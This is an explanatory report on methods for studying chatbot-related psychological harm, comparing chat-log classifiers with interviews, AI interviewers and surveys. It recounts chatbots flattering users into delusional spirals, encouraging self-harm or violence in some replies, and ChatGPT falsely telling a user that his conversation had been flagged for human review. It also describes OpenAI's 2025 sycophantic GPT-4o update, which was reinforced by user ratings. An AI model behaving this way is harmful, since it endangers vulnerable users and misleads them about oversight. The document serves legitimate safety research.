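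Finally, researchers can compare an account with records, such as chat logs, sleep data from a watch, bank statements or messages to friends. SPIRALS, a Stanford University research project, invites people who have had a harmful experience with a chatbot to describe it and, if they wish, share their transcripts. Making transcripts optional probably brings in people who would otherwise not take part, but those who share them may differ from those who don't.

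It is best to record the person's account before anyone opens the log, because reading the log could replace the memory the researcher wants to study. If the two differ, the log establishes what the chatbot wrote. Ruth may remember that it told her to leave Daniel when it wrote only that she deserved to feel safe. She would be wrong about the words, but her mistake could show how she understood them when she decided what to do.

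## What happens when transcripts and personal accounts cover the same people?

Few researchers can compare more than a handful of people's own accounts with their chat logs, because companies hold the logs and outsiders do most of the interviewing. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) could do it for hundreds of people in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, because their team included both OpenAI staff and MIT Media Lab researchers.

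### Where flags and questionnaires agreed

The team wrote 25 classifiers to detect signs of emotional involvement, which they call affective cues. Five check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 detect details, such as the chatbot using a pet name or the user seeking support. The classifiers ran automatically, so nobody read ordinary users' conversations.

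In the first of two studies, which began in late 2024, the team classified over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of voice users. They also offered both groups a short survey in a pop-up window and received 4,076 responses. For about 400 people, they could compare the survey answers with classifier results.

People who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" set off the five broad classifiers more often. More of their conversations also contained affection, requests for support, or language that treated ChatGPT as human. This supports the classifiers, because the survey answers came from outside the transcripts. But it is a fairly easy test, since people who think of ChatGPT as a friend will probably talk to it like one, and it doesn't show whether the friendship harmed them. The survey pop-up also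 appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

In the second study, a randomised trial, researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the trial. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They had also agreed to let the researchers analyse their 31,857 conversations.

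| Group in the trial | Their conversations | Their questionnaires | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who were lonelier at the start | More affective cues | More loneliness | Yes |
| People with high early scores for dependence or problematic use | No similar increase in cues | More dependence or problematic use | No |
| People who used ChatGPT the most | More cues | More dependence and problematic use, less contact with others | Yes |
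| People assigned personal topics | More cues than the other two topic groups | More loneliness but less dependence and problematic use than people with no set topic | Partly |

The classifier and the established questionnaire didn't match on dependence, which should worry any company that measures dependency from transcripts. Wallach and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison as one test of validity. One possible reason for the mismatch is that people may be dependent without showing it in what they type, or may misjudge their own dependence. Most participants also did little more than the required five minutes a day, so few may have been dependent enough for it to show. And the researchers took the early dependence scores at the end of the first week, when everyone had already been using the chatbot for several days.

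The group assigned personal topics shows how a count of emotional conversations can mislead. These participants talked about things like their most treasured memory because the researchers had told them to. A company looking only at the classifier results might have judged them most at risk of dependence. But for the same amount of use, they reported less dependence than people who could talk about anything, although this difference faded among heavier users.

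The agreement about heavy use is also weaker than it looks. The trial flagged a whole conversation if any one message was flagged, so a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. The trial also can't show that heavy use caused people to see less of others, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation in that change.

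Random assignment helped explain a pattern in ordinary use. In an earlier sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence of more affective cues in voice conversations. For the same amount of use, people assigned to voice also reported less loneliness and dependence than those assigned to text. The most likely explanation for the earlier pattern is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, rather than that voice makes people emotionally involved.

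On average, participants in the trial were less lonely at the end but also spent less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of either change was due to ChatGPT. In the first study, a small share of heavy users showed more and more affective cues over the months. The researchers also could not determine whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in the users' lives was responsible, though they could have asked some of those users.

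### Collaboration or automation?

Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals and found a mismatch between how they described their work with AI and how people used Claude in conversations. In the interviews, 65% said AI's main role was augmentation, meaning that it worked on tasks with them, and 35% said it was automation, meaning that it did tasks for them. In an analysis of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation.

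People may exaggerate how much they contribute, possibly because of the social stigma of using AI at work, which 69% of the general sample mentioned. One fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process". But Anthropic also lists other explanations under which both figures would be correct.

The interviews and the conversations came from different people. Anthropic recruited the professionals through crowdwork platforms and did not require them to use Claude. Some may use Claude for one kind of task and another company's chatbot for the rest, so they would describe both in an interview, but Anthropic's conversation data would cover only their use of Claude.

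People may also edit a chatbot's output after the chat ends. Ruth sent Claude's draft unchanged. If she had spent an hour rewriting it first, the transcript would be identical and a classifier would still label the chat as automation, but Ruth could fairly say that she and Claude had written the message together.

A further explanation, which Anthropic doesn't list, is that the figures count different things. As Anthropic's text describes them, the 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of tasks. Suppose 65 out of 100 people mostly collaborate with AI, but only on 60% of their tasks, and the other 35 collaborate on 20% of theirs. If everyone has the same number of tasks, then

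(65 × 60% + 35 × 20%) / 100 = 46%

So 65% of people could truthfully say that they mainly collaborate, even though most tasks were automated.

The gap therefore doesn't show that either source is wrong. Researchers could check by reviewing a sample of conversations with the people who had them and asking what they did with each answer. The interviews suggest that people can be candid about this when the questions are specific enough. All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

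### Delusional spirals in logs and interviews

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* starts with 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them, then examines what the chatbot had written. The researchers obtained some users' logs through a survey and others through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages per user, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

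The team read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message against the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. On a test set of 560 messages, the model's agreement with the majority of human raters had a kappa of 0.566, slightly below the 0.613 among the raters themselves. Agreement varied widely between codes, and the model's kappa was only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

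By this count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were highly significant, and in 21.2% it implied that it had feelings or was conscious. More than 70% of its messages counted as sycophantic (the paper also gives a figure of over 80%), but this category includes replies that summarise what the user has just said, as a good listener might.

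Two researchers checked every flag on the most serious messages. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. They did not check unflagged messages in the same way, so they may have missed some. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 17% as the rate of encouraging violence, which looks like the discouragement rate reported by mistake.

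Yang and colleagues were interviewing people about the same kind of experience at around the same time:

| | Chat logs (19 people) | Interviews (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the chatbot was conscious | At least one message in all 19 logs, but a main theme in nine | Several participants |
| Grand theories or discoveries | Pseudoscientific theories were a main theme in nine logs | A recurring pattern |
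| Praise from the chatbot | Measured message by message | Remembered as strong, without amounts |
| Replies to suicidal thoughts | Measured | Not among the reported themes |
| Lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships | None of the 28 codes covers these | Reported |
| Contact with outsiders | Two users felt a need to tell the authorities or the media | Some had contacted outsiders, publicised their work or pursued patents |

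The two studies mostly complement each other. Only the logs show how often the chatbot responded badly to someone in danger, but they give little idea of how the spirals harmed people, which the interviews describe. One of the 19 users died by suicide, so only a log and other people's memories can show what happened to that person.

Transcripts and interviews seem to disagree about how many people thought the chatbot was conscious, with 19 out of 19 in the transcripts and "several" in the interviews. But the transcript count includes anyone with just one coded message, and even a very accurate classifier would probably flag at least one of each user's thousands of messages by mistake. When the researchers summarised each log as a whole, they identified AI sentience as a theme in nine, which is closer to the interviews. A user may also type "you're as self-aware as I am" while half joking,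 and an interviewer can ask how seriously the user meant it.

Many of the 19 users also took part in the interviews, and the chat-log paper reports that their accounts corroborate their logs. But neither study has published a person-by-person comparison, which could show whether people remember roughly when a belief began, who suggested it first, or how often they questioned it.

The sample also makes agreement more likely. The researchers left out logs that didn't appear to show delusions, which is reasonable in a study of delusional spirals. But this would have removed anyone who reported harm but whose transcript looked normal, so the remaining 19 can't provide an estimate of how often a transcript confirms a person's report.

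Neither source establishes what caused the spirals. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, perhaps because romance kept people talking or because people who were already deeply involved were more likely to express such interest. Jared Moore, who led the chat-log study, cautiously told Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

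### Allan Brooks

One case has a first-hand account, a full log and a record of what the company did when the user complained. Over nearly a month in spring 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. It told him he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to government agencies. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

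Brooks later gave his transcripts, which run to over a million words, to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened after Brooks realised he had been misled. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When he asked whether this was true, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that ChatGPT had also triggered one manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review.

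ChatGPT had made this up. It could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler confirmed this by emailing OpenAI; neither Brooks nor his transcript could have established it. The log shows that Brooks was sceptical and asked the right question, which he might have had trouble proving from memory.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing a "severe psychological impact" and offering to share his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the details it stored about him. He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm". The next reply was a general message about chatbots making mistakes. It suggested giving bad responses a thumbs-down, which rates only one message, though he was reporting a month of delusion. He wrote a third time and sent files of excerpts,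 but still got no sign that anyone had examined them.

Adler also reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks, so software could recognise the problem from the text. This doesn't establish that OpenAI was running those tools on his conversations in spring 2025, or that anyone would have seen the result. The company had the transcript and then received a personal account that explained why it mattered, but there is no sign that anyone connected them.

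The case is strong evidence of what ChatGPT did and how OpenAI handled the complaint, but weaker evidence about other users. Adler met Brooks through a New York Times reporter who had written about him, and a case usually reaches a newspaper because it is extreme. Brooks also helped connect the chat-log paper's researchers with participants, according to that paper, so his case is not entirely independent of the other research on spirals.

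### Companion users on Reddit

Researchers without access to chat logs sometimes use public posts instead. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* followed 1,984 Reddit users from a year before to a year after their first post in a forum about Replika, a companion app. It compared them with similar people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither. Classifiers estimated how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

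On the study's main measure, loneliness in the Replika users' posts was 63% to 106% higher than in the comparison groups, and suicidal thoughts were 28% to 52% higher. These are relative differences between small numbers. With a second method, which compared how the groups changed over time, the difference in loneliness was about half a percentage point.

The comparison groups also account for much of the difference. Between the study's before and after measurements, loneliness barely changed among Replika users (0.03) but clearly fell in the other three groups (0.30 to 0.47). Replika users may therefore have missed an improvement they would otherwise have had. That could count as harm compared with how they would have fared without Replika, but hardly compared with their own past. An interviewee could truthfully say "I'm no lonelier than I was before Replika" and still be worse off for having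 used it.

Other explanations are possible. People who start posting in a Replika forum will write more about companionship and being alone, even if they feel the same as before. They may have turned to Replika because of a break-up or a death, which could also explain their later distress. The comparison users may have looked less lonely in the second year partly because the researchers had matched them to Replika users based on an unusually lonely first year.

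The researchers also interviewed 18 separately recruited companion users. Some said that a companion eased their loneliness or let them rehearse difficult conversations. The interviews also suggested two ways companions might make loneliness worse. Some users faced disapproval when they talked about chatbots or when family and friends saw how much they used them, which may have made these users less willing to reach out to people. Human company could also start to seem like hard work compared with a companion that was always available. One interviewee no longer saw the need for friends, saying "I feel like Replika is enough for me", and said that trying to spend more time with people "never really works".

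These accounts make the statistical result easier to believe, because they suggest how a companion could keep someone lonely. But they can't confirm that this happened to the 1,984 people on Reddit, who may never have faced disapproval or given up on their friends. Someone who is content with Replika alone might not write lonely posts, so the classifier could miss the withdrawal that the interviews describe. A stronger study would interview some of the Reddit users whose posts changed most and some whose posts didn't change.

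### What to do with each result

When researchers have both a transcript and an account from the same person, harm may appear in both, in only one, or in neither. Brooks's transcript and account both clearly show harm. In the ChatGPT trial, participants with personal topics often had emotional conversations without reporting more dependence. Some people with high dependence scores had ordinary-looking conversations.

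Disagreement between a transcript and a personal account is often the most informative result, because it points to a missing fact that someone can look for. Agreement needs checking too, since a man who has reread his log with a support group may describe it accurately without remembering much of it. If neither source shows harm, there may have been none, or the change may have been too slow for anyone to notice, as in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

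| Result | What could explain it | What the researcher should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both show harm | The chatbot caused it, or it worsened a problem that had already begun | Report the chatbot's behaviour to the developer without waiting for proof of cause. Find out whether the person reread the log before giving the account. Look for messages, medical records or relatives' memories from before the chats began. |
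| Only the transcript shows harm | The classifier made a mistake, the user was role-playing, the user ignored the advice, or the user hasn't recognised the harm | Have a person read the whole conversation. Ask the user what happened afterwards, without suggesting that anything went wrong. With the user's permission, ask someone close to them. |
| Only the person reports harm | It happened after the chat or in another app, the classifier has no category for it, or something else caused it | Go through the log with the person and ask which moments mattered. Check for missing or deleted chats. If other users describe the same thing, write a new category and search for it. |
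| Neither shows harm | There was none, or it was gradual, unnoticed or fell on someone else | Follow up a random sample of such users some months later, and compare them with people who didn't use the chatbot. Where possible, ask the people around them too. |

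## Can interviews be run and analysed at the scale of transcripts?

Yang and colleagues interviewed nine people about delusional spirals, and Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support. By comparison, Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers over 1.5 million conversations. Whether nine or 18 people are enough depends on the research question.

### How many interviews are enough?

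Interviewers often stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews seem to add nothing new. If the last few participants all describe coming to trust a chatbot in the same ways as earlier participants, the researcher may reasonably think that another interview would be wasted.

Braun and Clarke regard themes as a researcher's interpretation, so they reject the idea that interviews can use up a fixed stock of them. In their view, the decision to stop is a judgment, and calling it saturation makes it sound like a discovery. Stopping too early can also miss uncommon experiences. If one person in 20 has had an experience, there is an 86% chance that none of three randomly chosen people has had it, so a researcher who stops after three interviews in a row with nothing new has learned little about whether it occurs. Saturation also comes sooner when participants resemble each other, which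 makes a narrow sample look complete.

If a researcher picks n people at random, and a share p of the population has had some experience, the chance of interviewing at least one person who has had it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| How common the experience is | Chance of meeting it in 20 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 10 | 88% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | About 300 |
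| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | About 3,000 |

These numbers hold only if everyone affected mentions the experience. If only half of them do, the researcher needs about twice as many interviews. A single case also shows only that something happens, not how it varies from person to person.

Researchers who study rare harms therefore recruit affected people through support groups, advertisements or screening surveys. They then can't estimate how common the harm is, and they usually have no unharmed people for comparison. If 20 people who went through a delusional spiral all say that the chatbot flattered them, the flattery may have caused the spirals, or the chatbot may flatter everyone.

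### How Anthropic Interviewer works

One person would need about 75 working weeks to conduct 3,000 hour-long interviews, not counting analysis. A language model can conduct thousands at the same time, and Anthropic built a version of Claude called Anthropic Interviewer to do this.

It works in three stages. In the planning stage, researchers give it their goal, their hypotheses about the people it will interview, and advice on good practice. It drafts questions and an order for the conversation, which the researchers edit. It then interviews each person in a text chat, asking the planned questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. Finally, a researcher works with it to answer the research questions from the transcripts and choose quotations. A separate AI tool groups the answers into themes and counts how many people raised each one.

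Giving the interviewer hypotheses keeps thousands of interviews on the same subject. Phenomenological interviewers instead try to set hypotheses aside, because an interviewer that expects people to be anxious about their jobs may ask about anxiety and miss something else.

Anthropic first tested its interview tool on 1,250 professionals, in interviews that took 10 to 15 minutes. The participants' accounts of their work did not match data on how people use Claude. Of the 1,000 people in the general sample, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future.

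Anthropic then invited Claude users to take part during one week of December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports what they said. Claude-based classifiers recorded whether each person discussed certain harms, and whether they had seen the harm first hand or only expected it:

| Harm | Raised it | Had seen it | Expected it |
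|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on AI | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Cognitive atrophy (thinking less well through relying on AI) | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Bad decisions because AI is unreliable | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Losing work or income to AI | 18% | 4% | 14% |

The column for people who had seen a harm includes people who saw it happen to someone else. For example, 24% of teachers had seen cognitive atrophy, presumably in their students. The figures therefore don't mean that 8% of users think less well than before or that 5% are dependent.

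Even so, 5% is about 4,000 people, far more than any human team could have interviewed in a week. Some of their accounts describe losses that a classifier run on their ordinary chats could easily miss. A South Korean user turned to Claude when a friendship became strained, and lost the friend. "I should have talked with that friend, not you", the user told the interviewer. An American graduate student said it felt like "an emotional affair" when they began telling Claude things they could not tell their partner.

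People who valued emotional support from AI were also three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The published figures allow a rough check. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 16% of interviews and dependence as a harm in 12%, and 22% of people raised at least one of the two, so about 6% raised both (16 + 12 − 22). That is 38% of the people who valued support, about three times the 12% among all respondents. Among people who did not mention support as a benefit, about 7% raised dependence, which puts the ratio closer to five, although rounding makes it imprecise.

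The people who get the most comfort from a chatbot may be best placed to notice its pull. Or people who are willing to talk about their feelings may just mention both the comfort and the pull.

### What the 80,508 interviews can support

Everyone in the study was still using Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that they had found enough value in AI to keep using it. Sampling only current users can affect the findings. In a separate Anthropic survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all.

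The order of the questions also favoured the positive. The interviewer asked what people would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, then whether AI had taken a step towards that, and only later whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". That wording invites people to name a downside of whatever they have just praised, which could explain some of the overlap between valuing support and fearing dependence. Anthropic replies that the wording would have affected every topic about equally, whereas the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the level expected by chance. This only partly answers the objection, because only some hopes suggest an obvious matching fear.

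A more serious problem for research on harm comes at the start of the interview. In two interviews that participants put online, *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*, Claude opens by asking the participant not to share anything private, "such as health details", or identifiable information about others. The request sensibly protects people whose words Anthropic might publish. But a person who followed it closely would leave out a psychotic episode or a hospital admission, and might leave out a partner too. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often the gravest harms occur.

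Claude conducted the interviews on its own website, so the interviewer was also the product people were using. The questions covered AI in general, but the South Korean user's "not you" shows that at least one person saw the interviewer as involved in the story. Some people may soften a complaint when they make it to the product it concerns, and others may sharpen it. Interviewing a random subset with another company's model, or with a person, would show which is more common.

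The percentages also depend on how the classifiers divided up the answers. Unreliability was a concern for 27% of people when Anthropic classified their answers to the question about concerns, but for 37% when it looked for the subject anywhere in the interview and defined it in terms of bad decisions. Both figures are valid, but a company that compared 27% one year with 37% the next would mistake a change in method for a rise in concern.

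### Why satisfaction does not show depth

After the test with 1,250 professionals, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% said it had captured their thoughts well. These ratings show that people will tolerate an AI interviewer, and even like it, but not that they told it anything a questionnaire would have missed.

In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues had 399 people discuss the values AI should follow with one of three chatbots. One asked fixed follow-up questions, and the other two used OpenAI's GPT models to adapt their questions to the answers. People liked the adaptive chatbots more (6.7 and 7.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the fixed one). But when researchers read a sample of 39 conversations, they found no significant difference in how rich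 the answers were. In all three groups, people usually stayed on the subject but seldom explained why they held a view (32% of passages) or gave a concrete example to support it (22%).

In one exchange from the study, a participant said that AI should never cause emotional harm. When the chatbot asked for an example, the participant imagined a chatbot telling a teenager with suicidal thoughts that there is nothing to live for. The researchers scored this answer highly for specificity and relevance. But the example was hypothetical, and the chatbot had not asked why the subject mattered so much to the participant. A human interviewer might have found out whether something had happened to them.

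Those models are now old, and 39 conversations may be too few to detect a moderate difference. The distinction still applies to newer AI interviewers, because people can enjoy a conversation that covers only their opinions.

### AI interviewers against human ones

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, had eight doctoral students in sociology grade interviews on subjects such as careers, housing and meaning in life. The human interviewers were doctoral students or recent graduates. The graders did not know which kind of interview they were reading. They gave each one a mark from 1 to 5 for how it compared with what human experts could achieve in half an hour, where 3 meant an average expert and 5 the best:

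| Interview | Compared with experts in an online text chat | Compared with experts face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the scores for the AI using voice and the human face to face are too close to tell apart. The clearest gap is between human interviewers who spoke and those who typed. This suggests that typing makes an interview much worse whether a human or an AI asks the questions, and Anthropic's interviews were typed. The graders also only read transcripts of the spoken interviews, so they could not credit an interviewer for a well-judged silence.

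In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a typed interview with either a human or an AI about times when they had needed help with their studies. The AI took three seconds to write a question and the humans took 39, so in about the same interview time the AI asked 31 questions to the humans' 14 and collected 65% more text. Answers to the humans were slightly more specific (3.8 against 3.6 on a five-point scale). That difference could easily be chance, but with so few students, the true advantage of a human could also be as large as 0.7 points. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, and current commercial models might do better.

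Five of the 20 students interviewed by an AI skipped questions a total of 22 times, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human skipped any. Guven and colleagues suggest that students may have felt less rude refusing a machine, or that the AI's many follow-ups became repetitive. If the first explanation is right, the skips are partly a benefit, because someone who feels unable to refuse a question about a bad experience has not freely chosen to answer it.

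To discover unknown harms, an interviewer most needs to notice surprising answers and pursue them. The AI was weak at this in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024), a very small early study that compared five AI interviews with six conducted by students. The AI made 88% of the failures to follow up a surprising or unclear answer, though it had followed up well in earlier tests with slightly different instructions. The students made different mistakes, and rarely repeated an answer back to check that they had understood it.

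Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested such interviews outside the seminar room in a larger study with the same main title. They assigned 1,039 people in Germany to AI interviews about migration but could analyse only 571. Many people gave up, especially those who had to use voice, and about a quarter of the records could not be matched to a survey because matching relied on people typing in a number. Interviews lasted about ten minutes. People who spoke produced twice as many words as people who typed, and typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. Participants said the interview captured their views better than a survey did, yet many would prefer a survey next time.

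Wuttke and colleagues also found that the instructions they used with GPT-4o did not work well with GPT-5, which strayed off topic and asked so many follow-up questions that interviews became far too long. They went back to GPT-4o. If a company repeats its interviews every year with its latest model, the interviewer changes each time, and this may account for part of any trend in the answers.

At the scale of thousands of people, the realistic alternative to an AI interviewer is often an open text box on a survey form, and AI interviewers compare well with that. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study of what makes life meaningful, people wrote 142% more in an AI interview than in open text boxes. *What 81,000 people want from AI* is also best read as a survey with unusually long answers. It doesn't replace an hour-long interview with someone who has been through a spiral. *AI-Conducted Interviews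 in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reaches a similar view from its own trial, and recommends AI interviewers for short, focused, low-risk work, to complement human interviewers.

AI could also conduct some phenomenological interviews that are hard for people to conduct. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer, built with the founder of the method it uses, for experience sampling with a beeper. Participants usually collect about six moments in a day, and an expert interviews them the next day. The AI can interview them as soon as the beep sounds, while the experience is fresh. Nobody has yet tested whether this makes the descriptions more accurate.

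### What people tell a machine

Ruth might tell a chatbot that she is ashamed of the message she sent, even if she would not tell a human interviewer. Some of Geiecke and Jaravel's participants said they could be more honest because the AI would not judge them. For a future interview, 43% preferred an AI and 19% a human. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents felt at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a person about subjects such as money and crime. But nobody in its first survey and only six people in its second felt more comfortable with the AI. People who feel comfortable also may not disclose more, which researchers could test by checking answers against records.

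*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive subjects that people might be embarrassed to discuss with a human, and for interviews where emotion is not central and complex follow-ups are not needed. Research on psychological harm covers sensitive subjects, but emotion is central to it and it needs complex follow-ups.

How the interviewer responds to distress matters most here. In their study of meaning in life, Geiecke and Jaravel instructed the model to send a code if an answer might indicate depression. The program then closed the chat and showed links to mental health services. This is a cautious choice for a general survey, but in a study of harm from chatbots it would end the interview with the people the researchers wanted to hear from, and some of them might feel that another chatbot had turned them away. A human interviewer can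 instead pause and check on the person, as in the study by Yoo and colleagues.

People may also tell a chatbot too much. *Disclose with Care* (2026) confirmed this in an experiment where a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive subject. Letting participants edit their transcripts afterwards with an AI's help reduced the personal information in them without making the answers less useful.

Publishing the transcripts increases the risk to participants. Anthropic released the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews, with participants' consent, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attempt to identify the 125 scientists among the participants. An AI agent searched for the work behind 24 interviews that mentioned a publication, and found it for six. In several cases, the interviewer's follow-up questions had elicited the details that identified the project.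 Questions that make an account more vivid can therefore also make the participant easier to identify. Someone who publicised a supposed discovery during a delusional spiral could be just as easy to find.

### Coding the answers

Nobody can read 80,508 interviews closely, so a language model has to do most of the analysis too, and it makes the same kinds of error as any other classifier. It does best with narrow questions. Geiecke and Jaravel gave a model one interview at a time and asked whether the person named a particular activity, such as caring for a pet, as a major source of meaning. The model answered yes or no, with a one-sentence reason. The correlation between its answers and those of human coders was 84% as strong as the correlation among the coders themselves. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels on ordinary conversations in 2025, people agreed with them 84% to 94% of the time.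 Agreement was lowest on the type of emotional conversation, the label closest to the subject of harm.

Judging the quality of an answer is harder. Cuevas and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how far each passage revealed a person's reasons and experience, but its ratings agreed so poorly with human readers' ratings that the researchers used only the human ones. People also find this difficult; Guven and colleagues' two coders gave the same specificity score to only 53% of answers.

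Finding themes that nobody specified in advance is the hardest task to check. Geiecke and Jaravel gave a model summaries of 68 interviews about careers and asked for the main themes and anything surprising. It listed personal interests, family influence, money and early experiences, among others. As a surprise, it reported that people sometimes change direction after unexpected events. The list is probably accurate, but someone could have written most of it without reading the interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel treat this step as a way to generate ideas, and warn that the model may answer differently if asked again.

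A summary of this kind could hurt safety research by keeping the harms everyone expects and leaving out an unusual one that only three people described. A team could guard against this by having people read 200 randomly chosen interviews in full and compare their notes with the model's list. By the formula above, they would have an 87% chance of reading at least one account of a harm that one in 100 respondents described.

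## How could AI companies combine these methods in safety work?

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time. The measurements looked good, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

### The GPT-4o update

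OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reached its launch decision. It ran automated tests of ability and safety. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The testers didn't explicitly mention sycophancy either, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back based only on the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well.

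The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Relying on user approval therefore probably helped cause the problem and made it harder to detect, because the A/B test measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded.

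The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the vibe checks, and OpenAI also called the launch "the wrong call", but both were judging in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, and if they felt that way about every second update, their unease was weak evidence. A clearer mistake was launching before anyone had worked out what felt off. If OpenAI had asked the testers to pick out the replies that bothered them, someone might have recognised the flattery and written a test for it.

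OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let interested users try some models early and give detailed feedback, and to block launches because of qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. A shorter OpenAI post from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change should help with users who later regret taking a chatbot's advice, but not with users who remain happy with a delusion.

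### How companies test for these harms now

OpenAI has added many tests since then. In October 2025, it introduced tests of emotional reliance and mental health in which language models grade the replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that model's safety tests, lists a mental health test in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published later in the same month as the system card, announced a set of realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The set covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, so it could include a conversation like Ruth's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for the GPT-6.1 Terra model, lists both tests.

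In December 2025, Anthropic described testing Claude on invented messages about suicide and self-harm. Some were clearly dangerous requests, some were harmless questions about subjects such as prevention research, and others were ambiguous. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers user wellbeing in a standard set of safety tests. Anthropic reports mixed results on these tests compared with the previous model.

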